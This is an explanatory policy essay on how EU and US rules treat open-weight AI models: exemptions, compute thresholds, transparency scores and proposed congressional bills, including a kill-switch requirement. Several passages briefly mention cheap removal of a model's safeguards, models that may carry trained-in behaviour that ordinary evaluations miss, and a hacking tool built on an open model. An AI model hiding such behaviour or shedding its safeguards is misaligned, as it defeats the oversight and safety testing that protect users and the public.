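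Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a developer qualifies for the exemption only if people can obtain the model free of charge, use it for any purpose, modify it and pass it on. The developer can verify users' identities. However, it cannot make money from the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not binding, but they indicate how the Commission will enforce the Act. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Muse Spark Open appear to fall outside the exemption because their licences put extra conditions on large businesses. DeepSeek's MIT licence and the Apache licence on Qwen and gpt-oss should meet the requirements.

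The exemption also lapses if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. The larger of the first Apertus models, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵, is well over it. DeepSeek-V3, the basis for R1, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, it comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk for other reasons, but the presumption would have missed the model behind the biggest shock open weights have yet caused.

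Developers of systemic-risk models must provide all the documentation, even if their models are open. They must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The exemption therefore mostly covers models with less potential for harm, which limits the damage if the theory behind the exemption is wrong.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the Act, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, and left the open-source exemption alone. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. That power suits closed models, but an order against an open model could remove the official download without removing the copies.

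### What open releases leave out

Anyone who downloads a model can see how many weights it has and how its parts fit together, but not where the training data came from, how the developer filtered the data, which tests the model failed or how much energy the training used. The technical documentation has to cover these, among other things. Without the exemption, regulators would have received that documentation in confidence, so the exemption in effect gives the public the weights but leaves regulators with less information about how the developer made them.

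Companies that build on an open model also lose out. They have to manage its faults largely without the developer's help, so they arguably need the documentation more than customers of a closed model do.

In 2024 Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University warned that the EU AI Act would reward "open-washing", the practice of calling a model open while withholding what outsiders need to examine it. They graded more than 45 systems on 14 aspects of openness, including data, code, documentation and licence. Many systems that developers called open source were open-weight at best, and developers were especially likely to withhold information about training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argued that a law should not rely on a single feature such as the licence, because a company can meet that one requirement and withhold everything else.

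More recent evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose average scores fell in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, both overall and in every area. These are the scores out of 100:

| Open-weight developers | Score | Closed developers | Score |
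|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Anthropic | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Google | 41 |
| Meta | 31 | Amazon | 39 |
| Alibaba | 26 | OpenAI | 35 |
| | | Mistral | 18 |
| | | Midjourney | 14 |
| | | xAI | 14 |

Open-weight developers scored an average of 50 for transparency and closed developers about 35, but without IBM the open-weight average falls to 39. The median score was 32 for open-weight developers (DeepSeek's score) and 37 for closed ones. The three open-weight developers with the most widely used models all scored below Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, none of which publishes the weights of its best model.

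IBM and AI21 Labs sell mainly to other businesses, as does Writer, the most transparent closed developer. Stanford CRFM found that such companies were considerably more transparent than others, which suggests that demanding customers may increase disclosure more than publishing weights does. The index covers only 13 companies, too few to separate the two effects. It also covers matters outside the Act's documentation duties and leaves out non-profit developers such as Ai2, whose inclusion would probably raise the average for open developers.

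Meta released Llama 4's weights without the kind of information the Act asks for. According to Stanford (2025), Meta published no technical report for the model, although it had published long ones for earlier Llama models. The exemption would probably not have covered Llama 4 anyway, since its licence restricts some users. Still, the release shows that a company can publish a model's weights while explaining less than it used to about how it made them.

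Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data recipe the Open Source AI Definition requires. The sixteen do not represent all open models, since Apertus and Olmo come with their data. The finding is better evidence about prominent releases, which are the ones most people use.

The duty to summarise training data partly fills this gap. The Commission's template asks developers to name the large public datasets they used and to list the web domains that supplied the most scraped material. If such a rule had applied in 2021, a developer that trained on the Pile would have had to name it, and authors whose books were in Books3 could have linked them to the developer's models much sooner. But the summary would not reveal whether the data included a benchmark of 400 questions or one person's medical records, so somebody would have to search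 the data to find them.

The exemption therefore ensures only the transparency it requires, which is public weights and basic facts about the model. Developers disclose the information it waives only if they would have published it anyway. A narrower exemption for fully open models would fit the reasoning better, since their developers publish most of what the documentation would contain.

The Act also imposes few duties on people who modify a model. Under the guidelines, they normally take on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 10²⁴ operations. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 would cost a few thousand dollars in computing, which would be far below the threshold.

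### Monitoring in the United States, and the debate over a ban

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. In July 2024, in response to an order from President Biden, NTIA advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. It wanted the government to collect evidence about the risks, judge it against set indicators and be ready to restrict weights if the evidence showed enough danger. This approach assumed that officials would see danger coming in time to act, but not that openness made a model safe or its developer forthcoming.

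Although President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, CAISI's tests of Chinese models are roughly the kind of monitoring NTIA wanted. However, a restriction can apply only to the next model, which may be much more capable than the last. About two months after GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on a test of building attacks, so anyone who had judged GLM-5.2 acceptable would still have known little about whether GLM-5.3 would be.

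In July 2026 the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models, according to Masnick (2026), a writer for the technology site Techdirt who strongly opposed the idea. Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights, which many AI companies signed. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, after their absence drew attention, and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick argued that the restrictions it favoured would remove most of what makes open models useful. In September, Mozilla's technology chief wrote that Washington had debated a ban "and declined it".

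The administration then went further than declining a ban and exempted American open-weight models from a new White House review of the most advanced models, as Hess (2026) reported in August in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. The review was supposed to be voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish its rules. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the rules were still secret and that it was unclear which models they covered. Conner described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

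If the reported exemption still stands, it treats open models more leniently when they call for more caution, because nobody can withdraw them after release. Competition with China may explain the exemption better than any view about transparency. In September Congress was also advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

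### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published the results of their joint investigation, in which they compare Chinese open models with telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

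Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs recommend building up American open models and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They want to know more about which models companies are running, and acknowledge that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that matches Chinese models on price and performance.

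The chairs trust openness much less than the EU does. They find that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". This worry is reasonable, because having a model's weights does not let anyone read off what its developer trained into them, but it also applies to American open-weight models. OpenAI did not publish gpt-oss's training data either, so a buyer who switches from Qwen to gpt-oss is trusting a different company. The buyer may have good reasons to trust one company more, including the laws each must obey, but switching provides no new way to check what the developer did.

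A practical advantage of a rule about federal contracts is that no one has to recall the model. The government can refuse to pay a contractor who uses it, but this works only if contractors know which models they are running.

The rule would also do little to prevent outside attacks. The House Homeland Security Committee describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Keeping DeepSeek out of the banks' systems would not have stopped the attacker from downloading the model.

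### How the bills in Congress would treat a model nobody can recall

Three major bills on advanced AI were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A fourth bill, introduced in July, deals with shutting down AI systems.

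| Proposal | Control before the weights are public | What could happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Risk assessment; assessment by licensed outside organisations for the largest developers | The government could stop further distribution, but not use of private copies |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | The same |
| SAFE AI Act | Testing by government evaluators inside the company; the Commerce Secretary could block release | Emergency orders, and developers liable for some harm |
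| AI Kill Switch Act | Developer must be able to suspend the system or shut it down | Impossible for private copies |

The right-hand column is partly an inference from how downloads work.

The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses the problem most directly. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a deployment change that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had sold API access to a model for a year would thus have to assess that risk before publishing the model's weights. Representative Lori Trahan revised the bill in November, so the details may have changed.

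However, the July text would cover few open models. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold ten times the EU's that Llama 3.1 405B would not have reached. The licensed outside organisations would assess only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending during the previous three years. That would include Meta but probably not Z.ai or Moonshot AI.

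The FRONTIER Act is also somewhat unclear about marginal risk. It counts help with making a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available". A developer might argue that GLM-5.3 already provides the same help to anyone who downloads it. Another clause, which excuses a model for repeating public information, requires that the information be available outside AI models. If regulators applied that test throughout the Act, a developer could not use the last open release to justify the next one, and the small increases in risk would be counted.

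Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a model is released. In principle, this approach suits open weights best, because refusing approval can't work once the weights are public. But testers would first have to remove the model's safeguards and train it for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, where they could do that kind of testing. Its emergency powers suit open models less well. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes authority "to stop dangerous models" in cases of serious and immediate danger, but does not mention open weights. These powers would start almost at once, while Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill would take 18 months to come into effect. For open models, it would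 be better if those slower provisions took effect before the emergency powers.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Liability could make a company more careful before publication, when care matters most. However, if someone fine-tunes a published model and it then breaks into a hospital's computers, a court would have to decide whether the original training or the later changes were at fault. Nobody keeps records of most private copies, so the injured party may not be able to prove either.

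The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Taken literally, this would forbid developers to publish the weights of any system the bill covers, because they cannot shut down copies that other people run. Congress could therefore ban the most capable open models without voting on an explicit ban.

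All of these controls work best on American companies, while the most capable open models come from China. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the US government should make safer open models a national priority to avoid leaving open models to Chinese developers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. In return for such protection, a government could ask developers for training data, code and test results.
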